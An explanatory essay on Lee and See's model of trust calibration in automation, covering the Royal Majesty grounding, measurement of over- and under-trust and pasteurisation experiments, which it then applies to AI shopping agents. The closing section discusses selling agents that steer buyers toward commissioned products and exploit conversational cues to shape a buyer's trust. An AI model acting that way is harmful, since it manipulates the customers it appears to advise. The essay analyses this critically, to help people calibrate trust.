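# Miscalibrated trust in AI agents: Lee and See's model and systems that sell

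## What it means for trust to match a system

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the branch of engineering and psychology that studies how people work with machines. People cannot check everything an automated system does, so they rely on it partly according to how much they trust it, and they may trust it more or less than it deserves. *Trust in Automation*, by John D. Lee and Katrina See (2004), gives the standard account of this mismatch, based on a review of research on aircraft, ships, vehicles and process plants. Its vocabulary is now also needed for conversational AI, including assistants that recommend products and agents that try to close a sale.

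Lee and See begin their review with two accidents. In one, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Lee and See describe this case in one sentence and do not identify the flight. The other accident is much better documented. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

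*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the ship's voyage. About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed alone. The autopilot could not detect the switch and stopped correcting for wind and current. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they used figures from the same GPS unit. An alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the fault, both figures came from the same compass and speed readings, so they matched and the alarm did not sound. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge still gave the right position, but nobody deliberately compared it with the GPS position.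 By the NTSB's count, the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, nearly the whole trip before the grounding (Lee and See's summary says 24).

The investigators named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as part of the probable cause. They also named poor training, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several warnings. He did nothing when lookouts reported lights that should not have been there, and he told the master he had seen a buoy that he had not seen. Too much trust explains a good part of the accident, but less than short accounts of it suggest.

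The opposite failure, trusting a system too little, is less dramatic. In fieldwork published in 1988, Shoshana Zuboff found that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Lee and See also quote an operator from her book who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable away from those signs once computers had taken over. The operator had lost the evidence that used to show whether the plant was running well.

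Lee and See describe the two failures with terms from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper. Misuse is relying on a system when one should not, usually without realising that the conditions it needs no longer hold. Disuse is rejecting a system that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers overlook how rare the danger is. If a fault turns up in one of every 1,000 checks and the alarm goes off wrongly in 1% of the healthy ones, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every real fault and learn to ignore the alarm. A further term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a function without regard for the people who must work with it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so the cause does not always lie with the user.

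### Trust and reliance

Trust partly determines whether people misuse or disuse a system. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Trust therefore matters only when the agent might fail and the person relying on it would lose something if it did.

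Calling trust an attitude was a choice among rivals. Some earlier researchers had defined it as an expectation. Others, including the most widely cited at the time, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, and a few identified it with the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See sort these out with a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. On the Royal Majesty, a belief might have been that the GPS had worked for years. Trust was the attitude that grew out of such beliefs. The officers then intended to navigate by the GPS, and reliance was the behaviour: they did navigate by it. (The review treats reliance as a matter of on or off, and admits that it is often a matter of degree.)

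Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Setting it up may also take more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people use it, and anyone who defines trust as behaviour will mistake the effects of these factors for effects of trust.

People may also use a system they don't fully trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Mary, a driver who doubts her GPS unit's accuracy but uses it to reach an unfamiliar place because doubtful directions are better than none. If the unit is good, Mary is right to use it but trusts it too little, and an observer who saw only the drive couldn't tell. Similarly, someone who buys the first item a shopping assistant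 suggests may trust the assistant, or may just be tired of looking.

### Above and below the diagonal

Lee and See graph a person's trust, on the vertical axis, against the system's capability, on the horizontal axis, which they also label trustworthiness. A diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness, so well-calibrated trust falls on or near the line. Points above the line represent over-trust, where trust exceeds what the system deserves, and this can lead to misuse. Points below it represent under-trust, which can lead to disuse. Lee and See call under-trust "distrust", but in ordinary English a person can rightly distrust a bad system.

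On this graph, someone who puts very little trust in a poor system is as well calibrated as someone who puts a great deal in an excellent one. A company that raises its customers' trust without improving its product moves them straight up, and off the line if they began on it. A point can also move sideways, roughly as it did on the Royal Majesty, when the system's capability dropped but the officers' trust stayed the same.

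The horizontal axis is a simplification because it shows only capability. For an autopilot, capability is nearly the same as trustworthiness. But Lee and See's fuller account bases trust on performance, process and purpose (what a system does, how it works and why someone built it). A very capable system built to serve somebody else's purpose would still sit far to the right on the graph, though it may not deserve the user's trust.

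### Resolution and specificity

Most systems are better at some tasks than others, and a single point on the graph cannot show that variation. Suppose a shopping assistant correctly answers 90% of questions about product details and 60% of questions about prices. Its user asks about each equally often and expects 80% of the answers to be right on either subject.

| Questions | Assistant's accuracy | User's trust | Gap |
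|---|---|---|---|
| Product details | 90% | 80% | 10 points too low |
| Prices | 60% | 80% | 20 points too high |
| All questions | 75% | 80% | 5 points too high |

This user trusts the assistant too much on prices and too little on details, and so tends to pay prices that needed checking and look up details that were fine. These errors partly cancel in the average, which is why the user looks close to calibrated in the bottom row. If two-thirds of the questions concerned details, the assistant's overall accuracy would be exactly 80% and the average gap would be zero, but the user would still trust the prices 20 points too much.

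This user's trust lacks specificity, meaning that it isn't tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment in its operation. Lee and See call the first kind functional specificity, and people are capable of it. In experiments their review describes, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Later findings are more mixed. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies, and in two of them a failure in one part lowered people's trust in the whole system or in separate systems of the same kind.

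Temporal specificity is the extent to which trust follows a system's changes over time and from one situation to another. When it is high, trust changes with capability from moment to moment, and when it is low, trust responds only to long-run changes. The Royal Majesty is a clear example of low temporal specificity. The NTSB concluded that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. That judgment of the GPS was fair for those years, but it did not apply to a voyage on which the antenna cable had come loose.

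Trust can lag behind a change in a system's reliability, and it can also overshoot. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues report, people were rather slow to notice such changes. They also judged a system that had fallen from perfect to 80% reliability as less reliable than one that had been at 80% all along.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of trustworthiness. Suppose, in another invented example, that the shopping assistant is right about 50% of delivery dates and 95% of clothing sizes, with its other functions in between. A second user trusts it at 70% on delivery dates and 80% on sizes. This user ranks the functions correctly, but their trust varies by only 10 points while the assistant's capability varies by 45. They trust the delivery dates 20 points too much and the sizes 15 points too little. If trust rises evenly between those ends, it crosses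 the diagonal at about 76%, so the user over-trusts everything the assistant does worse than that and under-trusts everything it does better.

Real users sometimes show this pattern. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but that participants in some studies trusted the unreliable systems too much and the reliable ones too little.

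### How researchers measure calibration

To show that someone over-trusts a system, a researcher has to measure both the trust and the system and then compare them, and most of the difficulty is in the comparison.

The most common method in the Wischnewski survey is to give different people systems of different reliability (60%, 70%, 80% or 90% in one experiment) and have them rate their trust on a questionnaire. Researchers take higher ratings for the better system as a sign of calibration. The survey's strong objection is that this result shows only that people can tell the systems apart, and all of them might still trust too much. Mehrotra and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which people have little trust in a nearly perfect system and only slightly more in a perfect one. Their trust has moved in the right direction but is still far too low.

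Other studies correlate trust with capability across several levels of reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues prefer this to comparing groups, and it uses more of the information. But it is not much better as a test for over-trust, because a correlation ignores differences in level and range between trust and capability. The second shopper, whose trust rises from 70% to 80% while capability rises from 50% to 95%, would show a perfect correlation if trust rose at a constant rate with capability. So would someone who trusted every function exactly 20 points too much.

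The alternative is to watch what people do. The same survey describes an experiment in which participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could either check an image themselves or hand it to an automated aid. The researchers rewarded speed and accuracy, so they could work out the best number of images to hand over. They could then classify someone who delegated 18 images as over-trusting and someone who delegated only 10 as under-trusting.

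In a more common design, participants receive advice that is sometimes wrong, according to Mehrotra and colleagues' review of 65 papers from 2012 to mid-2022. Researchers record how often participants follow correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. Some also record how often participants switch from their own first answer to the system's. Following incorrect advice suggests misuse and rejecting correct advice suggests disuse, so the two rates are worth reporting separately, but many studies add them into one score.

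Matching even these rates to accuracy can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the shopping assistant quotes 100 prices, 60 of them right, and the user cannot tell which. A user who accepts every price makes 60 sound decisions. A more cautious user who accepts 60 at random, to match the assistant's accuracy, can expect to accept 36 right prices and reject 16 wrong ones, for only 52 sound decisions. Lee and See allow for this when they note that relying on an imperfect system can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. The count also treats every mistake as equally bad, but a shopper who can check a price in ten seconds would not. The accuracy rate alone does not determine how much reliance is justified, because that also depends on how harmful errors are and how much effort checking takes.

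Behaviour also doesn't reliably show the attitude behind it, as Mary's case illustrates. People may hand work to a machine because they trust it or, as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, to have less to do. Questionnaires measure the attitude more directly, and researchers use them more often. Nearly 40% of the papers in the Mehrotra review used trust ratings, about 26% used behaviour, and nearly 20% used both. The rest reported no user study that measured appropriate trust. When a study uses both measures, their results can conflict.

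Nobody knows how to convert a trust rating into the units used to measure a system. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 80% if divided by 5, or 75% if 1 counts as zero, but neither figure means that the person expects that share of answers to be right. Wischnewski and colleagues state more generally that trust and capability can't be compared directly, because both are latent quantities that researchers must infer from indicators, and the two lie on different scales. Mehrotra and colleagues add that a robot's appearance or manner may shift people's ratings even when the robot is perfectly reliable.

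The invented shoppers avoid the problem only because their trust is given as a percentage. This is slightly inaccurate, because in Lee and See's model the expectation that 80% of answers will be right is a belief, and trust is the attitude based on that belief.

Researchers have tried to divide the trust scale into distinct levels. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, surveyed 711 people about facial recognition for police work and 227 about payment by face. Participants watched a short video about the technology, filled in a nine-item trust questionnaire, and picked one of seven phrases ranging from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers then looked for the range of questionnaire scores that went with each phrase. Seven phrases proved too many, so they merged neighbouring ones until they had four groups whose scores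 differed clearly in both surveys.

Beltrão and colleagues read complete trust as a sign of possible over-trust. They may well be right, but their participants judged a hypothetical system from a video, and the method doesn't measure how well the system would work. The label therefore rests on a general view that trust should be moderate to high, whereas on Lee and See's diagonal, the right level of trust depends on how good the system is. Beltrão and colleagues also say that scores depend on context and are hard to compare across assessments.

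Laboratory experiments are also limited because trust involves vulnerability, and most can offer only a token amount. About 78% of the user studies that Mehrotra and colleagues examined included some element of risk, mostly points to lose or a bonus to earn. Just one used a task that was risky in itself, taking apart vehicle batteries. Around a third measured trust only once, so they could not test temporal specificity. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among their 96. A participant who over-trusts a pothole detector in a laboratory loses a few points or a small bonus, while a shopper who over-trusts a real assistant on prices loses money by overpaying.

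## How Lee and See explain trust, and the experiments behind their model

The officers of the Royal Majesty had years of evidence that their GPS unit worked, but they apparently gave little thought to how it behaved when it lost its antenna. Lee and See treat these as different kinds of information about a system. Their model covers which kinds a person has, how people turn information into trust, and how trust then affects what they see next.

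### Performance, process and purpose

Performance is what a system does, including its past record and its present reliability and ability. Process is how it works, including whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why somebody built it, including whether people are using it as intended. An operator may trust an automatic pump because it has held the right flow all week (performance), because its control method makes sense (process), or because its makers designed it for this sort of plant (purpose).

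The terms come from a 1992 paper by John D. Lee and Neville Moray. They resemble the three grounds for trusting another person that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman set out in 1995: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability corresponds to performance. Integrity, which means keeping to principles the truster accepts, corresponds to process, because both involve acting consistently. Benevolence, or goodwill towards the truster, corresponds to purpose. This last match is the weakest, because a machine has no goodwill and Lee and See have to consider its designers' intentions instead.

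Lee and See sort the vocabulary of 14 earlier works under the three bases of trust, but not always consistently. Their definition puts predictability under performance, yet they put predictability under process when they classify a 1967 study. The bases are more useful as a checklist of what trust might depend on than as three cleanly separable quantities.

People seem to respond to more than performance, though. In Lee and Moray's experiment, participants rated their trust on a separate scale for each basis. Changes in the plant's performance affected the performance rating most, while a fault affected the process rating most. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) provides more evidence from a computer game. Players had 20 seconds to count the odd circles hidden in a grid, with help from an automated searcher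 that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of those it found. The searcher moved along the rows, wandered at random, or went straight to each target. Two of the researchers had found earlier that people trusted more capable searchers more, and also gave higher ratings to searchers whose movements they could follow. Going straight to the targets was the best method, but it looked much like wandering to a player who couldn't see the targets.

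People also infer one basis of trust from another. An operator who sees a pump perform well may conclude that its control method is sound, and then that its makers intended it for this job. Someone who starts with the manual can reason in the other direction, from purpose to process to expected performance. These inferences can be wrong. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS unit kept showing plausible positions after it had switched to dead reckoning, so the crew could not tell from its apparent performance that the process had changed.

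Trust suffers when its bases conflict. Lee and See give the example of a manager whose actions don't match the intentions they express. They also argue that trust is fragile when it rests on one basis and steadier when it rests on several. If someone trusts a shopping assistant only because its last ten suggestions were good, a bad one leaves them little reason to keep trusting it. If they also know that it uses a weekly price list, they can blame one wrong price on the list. The argument is plausible, but the studies Lee and See cite for it concern trust between people. Misplaced trust will also be harder to correct when it rests on several bases, a drawback they don't discuss at length.

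Researchers disagree about the order in which the bases matter. Psychologists had proposed that trust in couples develops first from predictable behaviour, then from a sense that the partner is dependable, and finally from faith in how the partner will act in new situations. Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to develop the same way. In 1996 Muir and Moray reported the reverse order in experiments with a simulated milk pasteuriser. Faith best predicted trust at first, then dependability, and then predictability. Lee and See's explanation is that operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it perform. They conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available and does not develop in fixed stages.

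Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment in Japan and found neither order. Dependability was the best predictor at all four points she tested, and accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in trust. But she recruited only twelve students and dropped three who let the plant crash. Her questions were also so alike that the answers were likely to agree. For dependability, participants rated how far they could count on the pump to do its job, and for trust, how far they trusted it. A further experiment with engineering students mostly favoured dependability too. These results weaken the best-known evidence that trust in a machine begins with faith, but they do not refute Lee and See, whose claim that trust follows the available information fits almost any order.

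### Reasoning, categories and feeling

Lee and See describe three processes by which people turn information into trust. In the analytic process, a person reasons from evidence. In its purest form, the person calculates how likely each outcome is and how much they would gain or lose from it. Some theorists think trust in business is mainly of this sort. Lee and See think such calculations are a good guide to how much trust would be justified, but a poor description of how people come to trust, since even experts seldom compare all their options.

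The analogical process takes less effort. People trust a system as much as they trust the category they place it in, much as they trust an engineer they have never met because engineers have to qualify. Reputation and gossip work the same way. In a 1995 experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. Etiquette can also suggest a category. If a system has the manners of a competent professional, people may expect it to be competent, whether or not it is. This kind of trust can collapse when the situation is abnormal or the category turns out to be wrong.

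The third process is affective, meaning it works through feeling. Lee and See give it the largest influence. In their diagram, the other two processes feed into it, and feeling affects reasoning more strongly than the reverse. One reason they give for feeling's large influence is that people can't fully model a complicated partner or machine, and feelings direct their limited attention to the places where something seems wrong. Feelings can also guide people when no rule applies and there is no time to think.

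They also cite neurological evidence. Patients with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex can still reason, but their emotions and decisions are badly impaired. In a gambling task, these patients chose immediate rewards and ignored long-term losses. Healthy players showed a stress response in the skin before risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they could say which ones were risky.

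These results are good evidence that feeling matters in decisions under risk. They don't show that it matters more than reasoning or reputation when someone decides whether to trust an automatic pump, because the gambling task didn't involve that decision. Lee and See also define an attitude as an affective evaluation of beliefs, so feeling is central to trust partly by definition.

The three processes help explain how trust can change even when the evidence about a system stays the same. Lee and See cite research in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant people, while submissive people preferred software that said "perhaps". The phrasing is not evidence of whether the advice is good. Once trust has formed, it also affects which later information people notice and how they interpret it.

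### The feedback loop

Lee and See connect these parts in a loop. Suppose an operator is deciding whether to leave a pump on automatic. The operator uses information from the display, the manual and other operators to form beliefs, such as that the pump usually holds its flow. As on the Royal Majesty, trust grows out of those beliefs and leads the operator to form an intention to use the automatic mode. If circumstances allow, the operator then relies on it. The display shows how well the pump runs, which gives the operator new information.

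An operator's distrust of the pump's automatic controller can persist even if the controller is excellent. The operator runs the pump by hand, so they don't see how the controller would have performed and get no new reason to trust it.

How serious this is depends on what the automation does. When a system only supplies information, people can ignore its advice and still see whether it was right. A shopper can compare an assistant's suggested price with the price they find for themselves. When a system acts, people can observe its work only by letting it act. A shopper who never lets an agent place an order won't find out how well it orders. Lee and See suggest this may be one reason trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's plant after the automation improved.

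Because of the loop, small initial differences in trust can become large ones. One operator trusts the pump's automatic control just enough to switch it on, sees it work, and comes to trust it more. Another trusts it slightly less, runs the pump by hand, and never learns whether the automatic control works. In Jieun Lee's first replication, three of the nine people in the analysis used only the automatic mode and three used only manual control. Differences in trust may not have caused this split, although the loop could produce one like it. The thesis describes the automatic group's trust as significantly higher, yet reports p-values above 0.4, so with three people in each group the difference could easily be chance.

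A trusted system brings the opposite danger, because people check it less. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less as their trust in it grew. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise found that operators watched automation more often when they did not trust it. Operators who aren't watching can miss faults, and the faults they miss don't lower their trust.

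In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only job was to monitor an automated system caught almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many. The second finding also held for experienced pilots and for rarer faults. Over-trust could explain the missed failures, but Moray proposed that checking less often may be sensible, because checking takes effort and failures are rare. If so, a missed failure doesn't by itself prove that someone trusted too much.

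### The pasteurisation experiments

Much of the evidence for the loop comes from simulated pasteurisation plants. These are microworlds, simplified versions of a real system that keep its essentials and allow experimental control. In Jieun Lee's version of the milk plant, a pump sends raw milk to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output tank, hotter milk burns and becomes waste, and cooler milk recirculates. The operator has to produce as much good milk as possible without letting the main tank run dry, and can control the pump by hand or leave it on automatic.

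Lee and Moray's 1992 plant made orange juice. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the design. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, each by hand or automatically, for 60 trials over three days. The first ten trials were training. After every trial, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10. A pump developed faults at trials 26 and 40. According to Dekarske and colleagues, a pump failed in a single trial on one day and in every trial on another.

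Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply when it failed. The drop did not depend on the latest trial alone, so Lee and Moray modelled trust as a time series. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

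T(t) is trust after trial t, P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F is the occurrence of a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, the φ terms determine how much the previous trial counts, and a(t) is random noise. The model is first-order, meaning it includes values from only one trial back. Because trust on that trial already depends on earlier trials, the effect of a fault fades gradually.

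Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation treats trust as a simple sum without justification, and that it needs measures of performance and faults specific to this plant. Dekarske and colleagues note that the instructions told participants to judge the plant on its predictability and dependability, among other things, which may have encouraged them to tie their ratings to performance.

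Lee and See write that the time-series equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation, the best-known figure from this research. That range doesn't measure the effect of trust alone. The abstract of John Lee's dissertation, which gives it as 60.9% to 86.5%, credits a model that combined trust with self-confidence and the biases of individual operators. The model is also partly autoregressive, meaning it uses past reliance to help predict current reliance, so some of the fit may only reflect operators' habit of leaving a controller as it was.

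The other evidence that trust and use go together varies in strength. Muir and Moray found a high correlation between the two. In Jieun Lee's first replication, the correlation between trust and time spent in automatic mode was 0.31, or about 10% of the variance. This result is statistically significant, but the analysis appears to count each person's 36 runs as separate observations, which would overstate the amount of independent evidence. John Lee's own follow-up gave stronger support, because his model still described operators' use of the automation when he changed the kind of fault.

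### Self-confidence

John Lee's model included self-confidence because operators could run the plant themselves instead of using the automation. They tended to choose manual control when they had little trust in the automation and a lot of confidence in themselves, and to use the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low.

Other experiments that Lee and See review fit this account. Errors by a vehicle navigation aid reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. People can also misjudge their own ability. In a 1993 study, participants had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. They undertrusted the automation, overrated themselves, or both, and the comparison alone can't show which.

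The comparison may work differently when the alternative is another person. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let people hand control of a pasteurisation pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was a second operator but was actually the same controller. Trust fell quickly in both cases when the pump's performance declined, but it was more closely related to delegation when people thought they were dealing with a machine. With the supposed human, delegation also depended on how people thought the other operator saw them, and those who thought they seemed untrustworthy delegated more. Conversational AI is a machine that talks like a person, so it does not clearly fit either case.

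### Inertia, and why faults differ

Trust has inertia, so it takes time to catch up when a system changes. Suppose a system's trustworthiness falls from 80 to 40 and a user's trust closes 30% of the remaining gap at each encounter. Trust falls from 80 to 68, then 59.6, then 53.7. After three encounters the user still trusts the system almost 14 points too much, and it takes six encounters for trust to come within 5 points of the system's trustworthiness.

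The calculation has the same form as a later equation by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also review:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB(n) + noise

In the example, s is 0.3 and there is no noise. B is the capability that the person believes the automation has, which may differ from its true capability. The example assumes that every encounter reveals the system's true capability, which was not the case on the Royal Majesty. Nothing the officers were looking at changed B, so their trust would have stayed high even with a large s.

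Gao and Lee subtract self-confidence from trust to get a person's preference for automation, which shows how inertia could lead to disuse. If the user's self-confidence is 50 on the same scale, they keep using the system until the fourth encounter lowers their trust to 49.6, then do the job by hand. If someone then repairs the system and its trustworthiness returns to 80, the user's trust stays at 49.6 because they no longer use it. One more encounter would have raised their trust to 58.7, and they would have started using the system again.

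Trust tends to fall faster than it rises, so a single rate of adjustment is too simple. Yang and colleagues had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person made 40 choices and rated their trust after each one. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. A failure lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong. It also lowered trust more when the person had been right before seeing the advice, though that difference was marginal. A success raised trust most when the person would have been wrong alone. Trust therefore depended partly on the user's outcome, even when the aid had made the same kind of mistake.

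Lee and See also report that a system that starts out unreliable gets less trust and less use even after it improves, and that trust holds up better when good performance comes first. But a good start can backfire, because people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they find that it isn't. The experiment described earlier, in which people marked down a system that had once been perfect, is consistent with this. An early record probably helps a system most when it leads people to expect good performance with occasional mistakes.

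A fault's predictability may affect trust as much as its size. Lee and See cite findings that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one. Operators can learn to compensate for a pump that always delivers too much, and people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Jieun Lee's first replication gives this idea limited support. She set the pump's output, its display reading or both either 10% too high or varying at random around the correct value. The pump's own errors had no clear overall effect on trust, but random display errors lowered it from about 83 out of 100 to 75. She concludes that the type of failure can matter rather little.

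Trust falls after a brief fault and then recovers. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it, and then starts to rise even though the machine is still faulty. This rise can be well calibrated, because a machine with a known fault is more useful than one with an unknown fault. In Lee and Moray's plant, trust did not return to its previous level. Jieun Lee reports that in *The more you know*, Kraus's (2019) study of trust in automated driving, drivers' trust kept growing and dipped only just after the car asked them to take over.

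Some studies suggest that trust collapses below a certain level of reliability, but estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%. A sharp drop in trust could be justified in some cases. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis which found that using automation that is less than 70% reliable tends to make performance worse.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir published the most influential later revision in 2015, reviewing 127 studies published between 2002 and 2013. They classify trust by what makes it vary. Jieun Lee summarises the scheme, as do Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues.

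Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on external conditions, such as workload and risk, and on the person's internal state, such as mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience. Some of it forms before the person first uses the system, based on the brand's reputation or similar products, and the rest changes as the person sees how the system performs. Appearance and other design features affect how people judge that performance.

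Lee and See had already discussed individual differences, culture and reputation, so much of this rearranges their material. The layers add a clearer account of the trust people have before they use a system. A person who has never opened a particular shopping assistant has no record of its performance to judge it by, but still has a general attitude to automation, an opinion of the company and perhaps some experience with other assistants.

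Lee and See treat self-confidence and workload as separate from trust, while Hoff and Bashir count them among the influences on situational trust. If a tired shopper accepts a suggestion without checking it, tiredness may have raised the shopper's trust under Hoff and Bashir's scheme. Under Lee and See's, it may have affected only the shopper's decision to rely on the suggestion.

A trusting disposition doesn't necessarily make people careless. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system, but this is one surprising result, and they say the idea needs more research.

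Other researchers have tried to build these individual differences into the mathematics. Dekarske and colleagues describe studies with simulated robots that grouped people by how their trust changed over time. The groups were "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers", and a single equation for the average person would describe the last two badly. John D. Lee and Erin Chiou have since taken a different approach, which treats trust as part of a two-way relationship in which the system also responds to the person. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, including Chiou, note that this theory is still conceptual and that few experiments have tried to model it.

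### From trained operators to consumers

The pasteurisation studies are the best evidence for how trust changes over repeated use, but they are a doubtful guide to consumers, few of whom prepare to use a shopping assistant as thoroughly as the participants prepared for the experiments. The "operators" in Jieun Lee's replications were students, and she trained them using Muir and Moray's procedure. In the first replication, they had a detailed manual and at least eight training sessions, and they had to keep their performance above 80% over four runs before the experiment began.

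Training and familiarity change the results. In one study, pilots were more used to automation than students and trusted it more. The students had more confidence in themselves and were less inclined to hand tasks over. Consumers could resemble either group or neither. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, points out that existing models include little about how trust differs between domains of technology, and calls the effect of domain an open empirical question.

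The plant's operators also had unusually good evidence. They could see how much milk or juice they had produced, and they used the same equipment dozens of times. Someone who takes an assistant's advice on a mattress may buy one mattress in ten years and never learn whether a better one was available for less. The equations apply to a series of encounters with feedback, so they are of very little use for a single purchase, where reputation and disposition probably matter more than how quickly trust adjusts.

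The experiments also cannot show much about purpose, because the operator and the automatic pump had the same job and nobody made money when the operator switched the pump on.

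## What changes when the system is selling

Lee and See's graph uses a single axis for capability and trustworthiness, which does not suit a selling agent. An agent that reads a hesitant shopper well, answers every objection and closes the sale is highly capable, but the shopper may still end up with an overpriced mattress.

The single axis also fits poorly with Lee and See's own definition of trust, which is about whether an agent will help a person achieve their goals. A shopper wants a good mattress at a fair price, while the shop may judge its agent by sales. The paper is inconsistent here, since it ties performance to the operator's goals but later describes trustworthy automation simply as automation that performs efficiently and reliably. A selling agent can fit that later description without helping the buyer.

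Greater skill can make an agent less trustworthy. A better understanding of what customers want improves an agent's advice if it recommends whatever suits them, but if it recommends whatever earns the most, that understanding helps it find the argument each customer will accept.

Many selling agents may still deserve trust. The shopper came to buy a mattress, and a shop that wants repeat customers has a reason to sell a good one. Much depends on how the operator earns money. If it makes $20 on any mattress, it has no reason to favour one over another, but it does have a reason to persuade the customer to replace their old one. If it makes 10% of the price, it also has a reason to favour expensive mattresses.

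### Whose purpose the system serves

A machine's purpose is essentially what its designers intended, and in a process plant designers and operators mostly want the same thing. A shopping assistant may reflect the intentions of the company that trained the model, the shop that deployed it and the brands that pay for placement, but the buyer sees only a chat window.

Lee and See's account of purpose covers both use as intended and goodwill, which conflict when the system is selling. A selling agent that closes a sale does what its designers intended. But goodwill depends partly on whether the other party has a motive to lie, an idea Lee and See take from a 1953 work by Hovland, Janis and Kelley. A buyer needs to know about that motive. Lee and See also expect that operators who know what a system's designers intended will tend to trust it to achieve those goals, which implies that a well-informed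 buyer would trust a selling agent to sell.

A motive also affects where a system's errors fall. Suppose a shopping assistant gives sound advice 95% of the time on products that earn its operator nothing, but only 20% of the time on products that earn a commission. If a fifth of its advice concerns commissioned products, it is right 80% of the time overall. A careful user might test it on products they already know, happen to pick ones without a commission, and conclude that it is 95% reliable. That estimate is 75 percentage points too high for commissioned products. The user's trust needs functional specificity, in that it should be lower for commissioned products, but the user can't see the contracts that determine which products those are.

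Lee and See cite a 2001 finding by Bisantz and Seong that sabotage affects trust differently from hardware or software failures. A seller's steering is deliberate, like sabotage, but it is also fairly predictable, so people can allow for it, as they can with the pump that always delivers too much. A buyer who knows that an assistant earns more on expensive models can give less weight to its praise of them. But a seller, unlike the pump, can change its behaviour when people adjust to it.

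Conversation makes the seller's motive easier to forget. In 2000, Cassell and Bickmore suggested that a computer could gain trust by using the social cues of face-to-face conversation. Lee and See told designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and warned that people might attribute human characteristics to a conversational machine and form false expectations of it. These expectations may concern duties as well as ability, as when a shopper assumes that a system that talks like an adviser has an adviser's duties.

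Lee and See also thought that trust between people is symmetrical, with each person aware of the other's intentions and trust, while trust in machines is not. That difference is smaller with conversational AI. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), research on trust in automation developed around bounded tasks with fairly measurable outputs, whereas a conversational system with memory changes in response to its user. Many such systems are also designed to foster trust. A selling agent can therefore try to influence the buyer's trust while the buyer is trying to judge it.

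### Advertising in the leading assistants

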